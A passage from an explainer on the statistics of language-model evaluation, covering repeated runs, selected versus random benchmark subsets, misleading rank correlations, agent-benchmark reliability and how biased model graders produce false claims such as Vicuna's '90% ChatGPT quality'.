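Repeated runs make sense when no more items are available. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 science questions. Suppose two models each have success rates like those above, with a correlation of 0.5 between their rates across questions. With one run each, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is about 13 points, and ten runs reduce it to about 7. (Miller gives 7.5 for ten runs, but uses a variance of 1/9 where these assumptions imply 1/12.) If each model instead used the same 1,980 calls to answer 1,980 different questions, the smallest detectable gap would be about 4 points.

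The ten answers to each question form a cluster, so researchers should average their scores and calculate the standard error from the 198 averages. Treating all 1,980 answers as independent would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

The choice between adding new items and repeating runs also depends on the task. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. The models were fairly consistent on each question about simple tables, but some of those questions were much harder than others. The questions about logical fallacies were more even in difficulty, but the models answered them less consistently. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the fallacy questions, and new items would help more on the table questions.

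Repeated runs are more valuable for a claim about benchmark accuracy. Once a model has answered the full test set, the only remaining chance error comes from variation between its own answers, and researchers can make that error as small as they like by adding runs.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent. Suppose a model's probabilities of answering each true-or-false question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets a question right if that probability is above 50% and wrong if it is below. The variance within items disappears, but the variance between items triples. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps. Lowering the temperature can also change the model's true score, so the test may no longer measure the model that people use.

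## Is a selected subset better than a random one?

Selection helps when the subset has to be very small. On MMLU, ten well-chosen items can usually rank two models that are 3 points apart, while ten random items need a gap of about 20 points. By about 250 items, random sampling does about as well. It also needs no results from earlier models and stays unbiased for models unlike earlier ones. Reports of near-perfect rankings from a few dozen items mostly come from comparing models whose scores are far apart.

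### Choosing items that stand in for others

Most selection methods follow the same steps:

1. Run a group of existing models, the source models, on the full test set.
2. Describe each item with a list of numbers.
3. Sort the items into clusters with similar numbers, one cluster for each item the subset will contain.
4. Keep the item closest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Run the new model on these items, and weight each result by the size of its cluster.

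The methods differ mainly in the second step. Anchor Points (Vivek et al., 2024) represents each item by how each source model did on it, so items that the same models did well or badly on are grouped together.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items. All the source models solve the same 50, only the larger models solve another 30, and only models trained on a lot of code solve the last 20. A three-item subset keeps one item from each group and weights it by the group's size. If a new model solves the first two items and fails the third, its estimated score is 50% + 30%, or 80%, whereas an unweighted average would give 67%. The estimate assumes that a model that solves one item in a group would solve the rest.

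**Item response theory.** tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 method by Polo and colleagues, describes items with a statistical model from educational testing. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, use its common two-parameter form, which gives the probability that a model succeeds on an item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The table compares two items of difficulty 1:

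| Model's ability | Sharp item (a = 2) | Blunt item (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

An item's Fisher information, a² × P × (1 − P), measures how much the item helps in estimating a model's ability. For a model of ability 1, it is 1 for the sharp item and 0.0625 for the blunt one, so one sharp item gives as much information as 16 blunt ones. tinyBenchmarks fits a version with several kinds of ability to the results of hundreds of source models, then clusters the items by their fitted values. Some variants also use the fitted formula for P to predict how the new model would do on the remaining items.

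**Choosing by content.** A new benchmark has no earlier results to learn from. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses GPT-4o to rate each item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. It compresses the ratings to three numbers per item before clustering. It also uses the new model's results to estimate how the model's success falls as each demand rises, predicts the model's results on the remaining items from that estimate, and combines this prediction with the cluster-weighted score. A cheaper version, Scales++ Lite, replaces GPT-4o with a small network trained to imitate its ratings.

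### The smallest gap a subset can rank

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) made the most thorough comparison of selected and random subsets in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* They used existing results for 366 models on MMLU and for 470 models on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and GPQA. In each of 50 trials, they randomly divided the models into sources and targets, built subsets with four selection methods and two kinds of random sampling, and checked how well each subset ranked the targets. Most subsets had 10 to 1,000 items, though GPQA is too small for more than 200.

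For every pair of target models, they checked whether the same model scored higher on both the full benchmark and the subset. They then grouped the pairs by the size of their gap on the full benchmark and found the smallest gap at which the subset ranked the pair correctly at least 80% of the time. If that gap is 10 points, the subset can't reliably order models that are 5 points apart.

With 10 items, the choice of method matters a great deal. On MMLU, the smallest gap between models that could be ranked reliably was 20 points with random sampling and 12.5 with tinyBenchmarks. Anchor Points did best at this size, and no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. These subsets were built with results from 300 source models, so the large advantage over random sampling applies mainly to benchmarks with long public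 records of model results.

The advantage of a selected subset disappears as the subset grows. On BIG-Bench Hard, the smallest gap between models that tinyBenchmarks could rank fell from 16 points with 10 items to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. By about 250 items, or 200 on GPQA, random sampling was competitive and every method could rank models 2 points apart.

Anchor Points went from the best method to the worst. When it picked 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, 47% of its clusters contained a single item, while the largest 10% of clusters contained half the benchmark. Each item picked from a large cluster therefore represented many others, and Yauney and colleagues suggest this is why the method stopped improving.

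Ordering two models correctly 80% of the time is much easier than reaching the 80% power discussed in section 6, and a coin toss would be right half the time. The true gap has to be only 0.84 standard errors for the measured gap to point in the right direction 80% of the time, but 2.8 standard errors for it to be significant that often. Random sampling therefore needs about 11 times as many items to show that two models differ as it needs to order them this well.

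Developers often choose between models with similar scores, and small subsets are least reliable for these comparisons. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, no method could reliably rank models less than 5 points apart, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, which left 21% of the pairs too close to rank reliably.

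The top model is easier to identify because its score tends to be further from the others. It differed by more than 5 points from two thirds of the other models, while a model in the middle of the ranking differed by that much from only a third. A small subset may therefore be enough to identify the top model but not to rank the models below it correctly.

### Why rank correlations can mislead

Many studies judge a subset by its rank correlation with the full benchmark, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. With 10 items chosen by Anchor Points, Yauney and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, although the smallest gap between models that the subsets could rank was about 6 points on both. The correlation was probably lower on GPQA because the models' scores ranged only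 from 21% to 45%, compared with 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard.

A correlation above 0.9 can even hide a complete failure to separate similar models. Suppose 20 models fall into four tiers of five, with scores near 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A subset that always puts the tiers in the right order, but orders the models within each tier at random, has an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.94. (Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs in the wrong order, would be 0.79.)

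Several reports from 2026 give correlations of this size. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models infer people's interests from their viewing histories. Model rankings based on 10 random users had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the ranking based on all 982. Each user's history leads to many predictions, so 10 users provide more information than 10 ordinary questions.

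But the scores reported for seven of the models range from 14 to 68, and most adjacent scores are several points apart. The closest two differ by 0.9 points, while the standard deviation of a score from 10 users is 2.9 points. If the two models' errors were independent, scores from 10 users would rank this pair correctly only about 59% of the time. With seven models, swapping one adjacent pair lowers a perfect rank correlation only to 0.96.

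*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) compared ways of choosing test items for audio models from a pool of about 16,000. With 50 items, scores from the best method had a Pearson correlation (which compares scores, not ranks) of 0.934 with the full benchmark scores, compared with 0.856 for random items. Selection clearly reduced the number of items needed to reach 0.95, from 164 to 67. With 200 items, the correlations differed little, at 0.977 for selected items and 0.959 for random ones.

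The 18 audio models ranged from a system with 1 billion parameters to large commercial ones. A Pearson correlation of 0.934 means the subset's error is roughly 38% as large as the spread of the models' true scores. If the error were the same but the models' true scores were only a third as spread out, the correlation would fall to about 0.66.

Larger sets of tasks can have the same problem. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu et al., 2026) divided a teamwork benchmark into 160 public tasks and 80 private ones. The two sets ranked the models very similarly (Kendall's tau of 0.88), but at the models' default settings, Gemini 4 Argon came first on the public tasks and third on the private ones, behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Overall scores ran from 19 to 77, but Gemini and GPT-6 Astra were 0.1 points apart, each with a margin of error of 3.5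 points.

A rank correlation is more informative when reported with the models' scores and the smallest score gap at which the subset can still rank two models. The correlation should cover only models someone might realistically choose between.

### Fifteen tasks from each agent benchmark

Subsets save the most money on agent benchmarks, where a single task can take many model calls. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cost more than $47,000 to run in full. They drew the same number of tasks at random from each benchmark, averaged the scores and compared the resulting ranking with the one from all tasks. The table gives averages over 500 draws.

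| Tasks per benchmark | Rank correlation | Same top model | Average change in rank | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 64% | 7.2 places | 94% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 76% | 5.1 places | 88% |
| 15 | 0.932 | 83% | 4.1 places | 82% |
| 20 | 0.954 | 91% | 3.3 places | 76% |
| 30 | 0.976 | 99% | 2.4 places | 63% |

With 15 random tasks per benchmark, the correlation with the full ranking is 0.932 and the cost falls by 82%. But models still move about four places on average, and one draw in six ranks a different model first. The subset's tasks also count toward the full ranking, so the two rankings agree more than rankings from independent tests would. This overlap matters most in the bottom row, because the smallest benchmark has only 33 tasks.

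A subset that reproduces the full ranking also reproduces its faults. Hardy and colleagues compared the full ranking with four agent benchmarks from outside the leaderboard. A simple average of the nine scores agreed with them only moderately, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.46. An estimate that adjusted for differences between benchmarks, tasks and agent software reached 0.79. Both figures are rough because each check covered only 6 to 20 models, but they suggest that the full ranking is an imperfect guide to which model is better.

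### When more tasks don't help

An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. Some models work much better with one scaffold than another. If researchers test every model with the same scaffold, adding tasks makes the measurements more precise for that scaffold, but it can't show which model would do better with a different one.

Hardy and colleagues express this as a reliability between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in measured ability that reflects lasting differences between models. With n tasks and s scaffolds, it is:

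reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/s + R/(n × s))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T is the variance from some models being better suited to particular tasks, S is the equivalent for scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain n.

Suppose M = 1, T = 2, S = 1 and R = 8. With one scaffold, reliability is 0.40 for 20 tasks and 0.49 for 200, and adding more tasks can't raise it above 0.50. Running 10 tasks with each of two scaffolds gives 0.48, almost as high as 200 tasks with one scaffold, and takes only 20 runs per model.

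On the real leaderboard, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the nine benchmarks. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind to a benchmark would have raised its reliability by at most 0.10. The reliability for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing with 300 tasks, would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

The problem largely disappears if the goal is to choose a complete system, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold. The benchmarks ranked such systems with a reliability of at least 0.93, because the scaffold's effect is then part of what they are meant to measure. For claims about models in general, using more benchmarks helps more than adding tasks. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, rather than using only one, raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

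### Models stronger than the source models

Selection based on past results assumes that new models will succeed and fail in the same patterns as earlier ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and no source model solved any of 30 of them. If the method records only right and wrong answers, those 30 items have identical records and fall into one cluster, even if they test different skills. A stronger model might solve 15 of them. The one item representing the cluster would add either 0 or 30 points to the estimated score, when the correct amount is 15. A random subset doesn't have this problem, because on average 30% of its items come from that group.

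Item response theory has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, the sharp item gave as much information as 16 blunt ones about a model of ability 1. A model of ability 4 solves the sharp item 99.8% of the time, so the result gives almost no information about its ability, and the blunt item gives nearly four times as much. A subset of the items that were sharpest for last year's models can therefore be a poor test of this year's models.

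Most of the evidence doesn't address this problem. Yauney and colleagues, Gan and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues all divided their models into source and test groups at random, so both groups contained models of every strength. Bean and colleagues did a harder test. They had results for 395 models on the 28,659 items of the original Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks. They selected items using the 300 older models and tested the subsets on the 95 newest. The table gives the average error in the predicted score, in percentage points:

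| Items | Random | Clustering by item response values | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite | Mainly item response predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 143 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 287 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 573 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 8.1 |

Every clustering method beat random sampling with 72 items, but with 143 or more, the differences were within the noise. This agrees with what Yauney and colleagues found for rankings.

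The predictions that relied most on item response theory were much worse, and adding items didn't help, which is a sign of bias in the fitted model. The newer models may have broken its assumptions, or it may have been fitted to too few source models. Another research group has argued that about 300 are not enough to fit the item values well. All 395 models are now old, so the test is better evidence of how well selection works for the next few months of releases than of how well it works after a large jump in ability.

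Scales++ avoids the problem of outdated source models, but it needs 16 GPT-4o calls to rate each item, or about 460,000 calls for this leaderboard. Doubling the random subset from 72 to 143 items cut the error to 2.7 points, below the 3.2 points for Scales++ with 72. If every call costs the same, Scales++ would become cheaper than doubling the random subset only after about 6,400 evaluations. That would happen much sooner on a benchmark where each item takes a long agent run. The Lite version can also rate the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

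Bean and colleagues also tested Scales++ on Humanity's Last Exam with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the questions, the average error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random sampling. With 2%, it was 2.9 compared with 3.2, a difference within the noise. The result is encouraging because all six are stronger than GPT-4o, which rated the questions. Bean and colleagues then released the subsets that had predicted these six models best. Like the winning prompt in section 6, these subsets probably did well partly by luck.

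### Selected subsets in safety tests

Spagliardi and colleagues applied item response theory to six safety benchmarks, scoring answers as "safe" or "unsafe" instead of right or wrong. They tried both fixed subsets and adaptive testing, which updates its estimate of the model's ability after every answer and then picks the item that is most informative at that level, so different models answer different items.

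The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the subset ranking and the full ranking for 10 models that were not used to select the items. The selection method for the fixed subsets adds whichever item most reduces uncertainty about the source models' abilities.

| Benchmark | Full size | Subset | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
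| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Selected items clearly did better than random ones on three of the benchmarks. On AIR-Bench the advantage did not last, since random sampling reached 0.93 with 38 items, against 0.94 for adaptive testing. On HarmBench, random items did at least as well as selected ones from the start.

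The most surprising result was on SafetyBench, where adaptive testing was ahead of random selection with 19 items, at about 0.71 against 0.46, but far behind with 3,000. Only 29 models had results on this benchmark, which left 19 models for estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination. With so few results, some items will seem highly discriminating by luck, and adaptive testing will pick them because it looks for discriminating items. This probably explains at least part of why it fell behind, because random items did equally well whether the researchers ranked models by fitted ability or by the share of safe answers.

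Even a subset that ranks models perfectly may be unsuitable for supporting a safety claim. Ranking depends on the items where models differ, so Spagliardi and colleagues discard items on which nearly all models behave alike before building a fixed subset. The discarded items include prompts that every earlier model handled safely. If a new model answers one of those prompts dangerously, testing it on the subset won't reveal the problem.

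Six prompts also cover at most six of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories. Even if the six were a random sample, a model that handled all of them safely could still fail on up to 39% of the benchmark's prompts. Because a selection algorithm picks them for being informative, the share of unsafe answers among them doesn't estimate the failure rate. A developer can use a selected subset to compare successive versions of a model with few prompts, but needs a random sample or the full test set to estimate how often the final version fails.

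## How do grader bias and small subsets lead to false claims?

On a small subset, luck can make one of two equally good models look better. A biased grader consistently favors the same one. Adding items removes the luck but not the bias, so with a biased grader, a larger test makes a false claim more likely to be statistically significant. A grader's high agreement with people protects against this less than it seems to. In 2023, two open models appeared to nearly match ChatGPT on 80 prompts graded by GPT-4, but were well behind it on broader tests. Many papers still omit the details readers would need to notice such errors.

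### Two equal models and a biased grader

Suppose people would find models A and B equally good. Only A succeeds on 10% of items, only B succeeds on another 10%, and on the other 80% both succeed or both fail. The grader favours A by 3 points, so its grades show only A succeeding on 11.5% of items and only B on 8.5%. The models still differ on 20% of items, and the formula for paired comparisons from section 6 gives the standard error of A's apparent lead.

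| Items | Standard error | Typical 95% interval for A's lead | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | −5.7 to 11.7 | 10% |
| 500 | 2.0 points | −0.9 to 6.9 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.2 to 5.8 | 57% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points | 1.0 to 5.0 | 85% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.8 to 4.2 | 99.7% |

With an unbiased grader, the last column would be 5% in every row. The intervals are correct for the grader's average preference, but they mislead anyone who reads them as intervals for the difference in quality.

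The false-positive rate rises with the size of the bias relative to the standard error. It is about 8% when the bias is half a standard error, 17% when the two are equal and 52% when the bias is twice as large. The standard error falls from 3 points with about 220 items to 1 point with about 2,000, so a grader whose bias is acceptable on a small test can be too biased for a larger one.

Small tests produce fewer of these false positives but exaggerate them more, since a lead on 100 items has to reach almost 9 points to be significant. Many comparisons use no significance test, and the model with the higher score wins. On 100 items, A wins about 71% of the time and B 22%, and they tie 7% of the time. On 2,000 items, A wins almost every time.

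The same bias can hide a real improvement. If B were truly 3 points better, the measured difference would average zero. With 2,000 items, the interval would run from about −2 to 2 points and would exclude the true gap 85% of the time. A developer would then have seemingly strong evidence that the improvement failed.

A grader this biased can pass almost any validation. Suppose its only mistake is to reject 3% of B's outputs when people would accept them. It agrees with people on 98.5% of outputs, and if each model succeeds 70% of the time, its kappa is about 0.96. Researchers who checked 50 outputs from each model would have a 22% chance of finding no errors.

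### False positives at high agreement

Arawjo simulated how often researchers would report a false difference if they ran standard statistical tests on raw grader scores. Each simulation began with human scores for groups that did not truly differ. Arawjo added a systematic bias and random noise to these scores to produce the grader's scores. The bias was zero, 0.07 or 0.30 standard deviations of the human scores, and the largest is about a third of a point on a scale of 1 to 5. The noise ranged from negligible to so large that the scores meant almost nothing. Most tests had between 60 and 400 items, and Arawjo generated 200 datasets for each combination of settings.

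A reliable test should find a false difference 5% of the time. Averaged over all the settings with randomly chosen human labels, the nine tests in the study found one 15% to 17% of the time on raw scores and 4% to 5% of the time with prediction-powered inference (described in section 3).

Surprisingly, the simulated graders had the highest false-positive rate on ratings from 1 to 5 when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. The rate returned to about 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This held for both the intraclass correlation and quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight. For scores on a continuous scale, the false-positive rate kept rising as the correlation with people rose.

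Random noise lowers agreement, but it also widens the confidence interval, so a bias is less likely to be mistaken for a real difference. A grader with little noise has high agreement and narrow intervals, so even a modest bias becomes statistically significant. The next table shows this for two groups of 200 essays that people score equally on average. The grader adds 0.3 standard deviations to the score of every essay in one group.

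| Grader's random noise | Correlation with people | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 85% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.89 | 77% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.70 | 56% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.45 | 27% |

The bias is the same in every row. It barely affects the correlation, because adding a third of a point to half the essays' scores hardly changes which essays score high or low. The shift does lower measures such as the intraclass correlation, so a grader with a bias this large can't score above 0.99 on them. That is probably why the false-positive rate in the simulations eventually came down again.

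A more accurate grader is still the better choice. When the simulated graders had no bias, the false-positive rate stayed at 5% at every level of agreement. The simulations varied bias and noise independently, but real graders with less noise tend to have less bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight graders on LLMBar, the benchmark with answers designed to mislead graders. The share of verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places fell from 32% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to between 12% and 15% for the strongest graders. Across the eight, this share had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy. However, a grader's agreement score doesn't show whether its remaining bias is small compared with the standard error.

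Arawjo also tested real graders on four datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena and ratings of app reviews. The nine tests found false differences 57% to 97% of the time on raw scores and 4% to 6% of the time after correction. The raw figures are much too high to represent ordinary practice, because Arawjo deliberately made the test hard by using a different grader for each group. Any difference in strictness between the graders therefore looked like a difference between the groups. The result is good evidence that the correction works and a strong reason not to change graders halfway through a comparison.

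**Right-or-wrong scores.** High agreement is more reassuring when the grader only marks outputs as right or wrong. Such a grader can't add a third of a point to every score, so it can be biased only by getting some verdicts wrong, and each wrong verdict lowers its agreement with people. Noise also does less to hide the bias. Right-or-wrong scores with an average of p have a variance of p(1 − p), however many verdicts are random, so a noisy grader's scores don't spread out as they would on a numerical scale.

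In the simulations, a higher Cohen's kappa reduced false positives for these scores, but at a kappa of 0.81 the false positive rate could still be about 37%. With balanced labels, that kappa means the grader disagrees with people on nearly 10% of outputs. If most of those mistakes go against one model, they can create a gap of several points between that model and another.

### A hidden improvement

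Arawjo gives an example in which a grader that favours longer feedback hides a real improvement. A student is building a program that gives feedback after practice job interviews, and adds about two dozen style rules to make the feedback plainer and shorter. To see whether the rules help, the student runs 60 practice sessions through both the old and new versions and has a grader score the feedback out of 25.

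The data are artificial, so we know that the new version is 1.5 points better on average. But the grader rewards length enough to cancel most of that gain. It scores the new version 0.08 points lower, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, which excludes the true gain. The student would probably drop a feature that works.

The student then scores 15 sessions by hand in both versions, without knowing which is which. The intraclass correlation between the student's scores and the grader's is 0.83, which seems to confirm the grader's result. But the correction, which uses the same labels to estimate how the grader's errors differ between the versions, puts the new version ahead by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

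Fifteen labels per version aren't always enough to correct the result. Arawjo repeated the example with 60 random draws of the data, and the correction changed the conclusion in about 63% of them. In the rest, the student would still have missed the improvement. The corrected estimates were right on average, at 1.46 points, while the raw grader scores averaged only 0.24.

### A false difference between student essays

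Another demonstration uses real essays and real graders in an invented scenario, where a researcher wants to know whether the quality of students' writing depends on the topic. The 860 essays cover four topics: being busy, distance learning, the impact of technology, and positive attitudes. They come from ELLIPSE, a collection of writing by US students who are learning English, and two trained raters had already scored each one from 1 to 5.

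The researcher takes more care than most, averaging scores from six models from six providers for every response. The grading prompt includes examples of each score level, taken from responses on other topics. Two people also rate 30 randomly chosen responses per topic without knowing the topic group. The model graders' quadratic-weighted kappa with these ratings is 0.66, which counts as substantial agreement.

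A standard test of whether the four topics differ gives a p-value of 0.00019. A p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if there were really none. Three of the six pairs of topics also differ significantly. For example, distance learning scores 0.17 points below positive attitudes, with a p-value of 0.0003. The researcher reports these differences as a finding.

The trained raters' scores for all 860 essays don't differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Their averages for the four topics lie between 3.06 and 3.15, so the largest gap is about half the one the graders reported for distance learning. The graders scored essays on being busy 0.15 points too high and those on distance learning 0.06 points too low. The kappa couldn't show this because it pooled the four topics. Correcting the graders' scores with the same 120 human-rated essays gives a p-value of 0.31,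 and no pair of topics differs significantly.

Arawjo redrew the sample of human-rated essays 300 times. The median kappa was 0.63, so the graders would usually have passed validation. The corrected analysis produced a publishable finding, meaning a significant overall test and at least one significant pair, in 3.7% of the draws, the same rate as using only the human ratings.

Arawjo is right that without correction the researcher would have been misled every time, but the 300 draws amount to only one false finding. Redrawing the human-rated essays doesn't change the graders' scores, so the raw analysis gives the same answer in every draw. The finding comes from one set of graders, on four topics that Arawjo chose because the human scores were nearly equal. It shows that a careful procedure can fail, but not how often. The graders were also fairly weak models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama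 3.1 8B, and stronger ones might not have treated the topics so differently.

Averaging six graders didn't help because they shared the bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* describes the same problem for graders that vote, and gives a formula for the majority's accuracy when their mistakes are correlated. If five graders are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 82%.

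### Vicuna and Guanaco

The best-known claims of this kind date from spring 2023, when researchers were trying to build open alternatives to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) introduced a 13-billion-parameter model made by training LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. In the announcement's title, LMSYS claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality" for the model. The figure came from 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. For each question, GPT-4 read Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers side by side and scored each out of 10. Vicuna's total score was 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

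In the note marked by the asterisk, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous tests. It also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. But it gave no confidence interval, and other figures in the announcement suggest a less impressive result. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. With 80 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 34% to 56%.

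A ratio of scores is also a poor measure of quality, because even bad answers score well above zero. LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, got 513 points against Vicuna's 694 in their comparison, so by the same logic it had 74% of Vicuna's quality. Vicuna's score also varied between comparisons. Its 80 answers got 638 points when graded beside ChatGPT's and 704 beside those of Alpaca, a weaker model. This 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

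*QLoRA* (May 2023) presented a cheap way to train large models and Guanaco, a family of assistants trained that way. On the same 80 prompts, the largest Guanaco model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. The paper did report an interval of 4.4 points on either side, and it averaged the scores over both orders of the answers. Guanaco scored 96.7% when ChatGPT's answer came first and 101.9% when its own did, so order alone could decide which model seemed better.

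The team also ran head-to-head comparisons and summarised them as Elo ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another. The table converts the ratings into the largest Guanaco model's expected win rate against ChatGPT:

| Prompts | Who judged | Guanaco's rating | ChatGPT's rating | Guanaco's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from Vicuna's evaluation | Human raters | 1023 | 916 | 65% |
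| 80 from Vicuna's evaluation | GPT-4 | 1022 | 966 | 58% |
| 953 from Open Assistant | GPT-4 | 1008 | 1015 | 49% |

Guanaco lost its lead because the prompts changed. Generous grading by GPT-4 alone doesn't explain the lead, since the human raters liked Guanaco even more. The larger set of prompts came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Guanaco's training data came from the same collection, which, if anything, should have helped it.

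*QLoRA* acknowledges that its human evidence was weak. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 among the human raters and 0.25 between GPT-4 and the raters' majority view. The human ratings put the smallest Guanaco model, with 7 billion parameters, level with the 33-billion model and ahead of the 13-billion model, while GPT-4 ranked it last of the eight systems. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about which answers were better, but still concluded that Guanaco could rival ChatGPT on this benchmark.

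**Later tests.** Members of the Vicuna team soon did the more rigorous study they had called for, the one by Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added ratings based on 42,000 anonymous human votes across all the models on its site. The table combines their results with the figures for Guanaco-33B from *QLoRA* and from *leaderboard table 20230619* (2023), a copy of the leaderboard's data:

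| Test | Vicuna-13B | Guanaco-33B | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT's score on the 80 original prompts | 92% | 97.8% | 100% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10, graded by GPT-4 | 6.39 | 6.53 | 7.94 |
| Elo rating from human votes | 1061 | 1065 | 1130 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.1% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

The human votes imply that Vicuna-13B would win about 40% of its contests with ChatGPT and Guanaco-33B about 41%, which is respectable for free models but clearly behind. MT-Bench also has 80 questions and uses GPT-4 as its grader, so the open models probably score lower on it because its questions are harder and have two parts. The gap was widest on questions with definite right answers. In mathematics, Vicuna won 18% of its comparisons with other models and GPT-3.5 won 64%, while in the humanities the figures were 48% and 54%.

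The training had mostly taught Vicuna to answer in the right style. Compared with the original LLaMA-13B, it closed about 71% of the gap to GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench but only 22% on MMLU. Guanaco's training did not improve its MMLU score. In *QLoRA*'s tests, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 57.8% before training and 57.0% after.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in models they trained on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. Yet on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, training on a broad range of ChatGPT's answers improved the models little or not at all. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised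 style, and raters without expertise or much time missed the factual errors.

Correcting GPT-4's scores with those crowdworkers' labels would not have fixed the problem, because the same style had probably impressed the crowdworkers too. People who checked the facts might have given a very different answer.

Claims that two models are nearly equal also depend on the comparisons that graders judge least reliably. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people almost every time when one model was far better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close. An average agreement rate over many pairs of models therefore overstates how reliable the grader is when two models are close.

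Vicuna's 92% was an accurate report of GPT-4's scores, but many people evidently missed the asterisked caveat and took a ratio of scores on 80 prompts for a general measure of ability. According to Gudibande and colleagues, claims like this spread through the technology industry and led many people to believe that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

### What papers leave out

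The count of benchmark papers in section 1 comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 17.1% used a model grader for at least part of the scoring.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 across the questions. The review can't show whether practice has improved since 2024. But even if the percentages were off by a sizeable amount, most papers would still lack any measure of uncertainty.

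If two models are equally good and differ on 20% of items, one will still lead on a 100-item test 91% of the time, even with an unbiased grader. A table of scores without confidence intervals therefore nearly always seems to show a winner.

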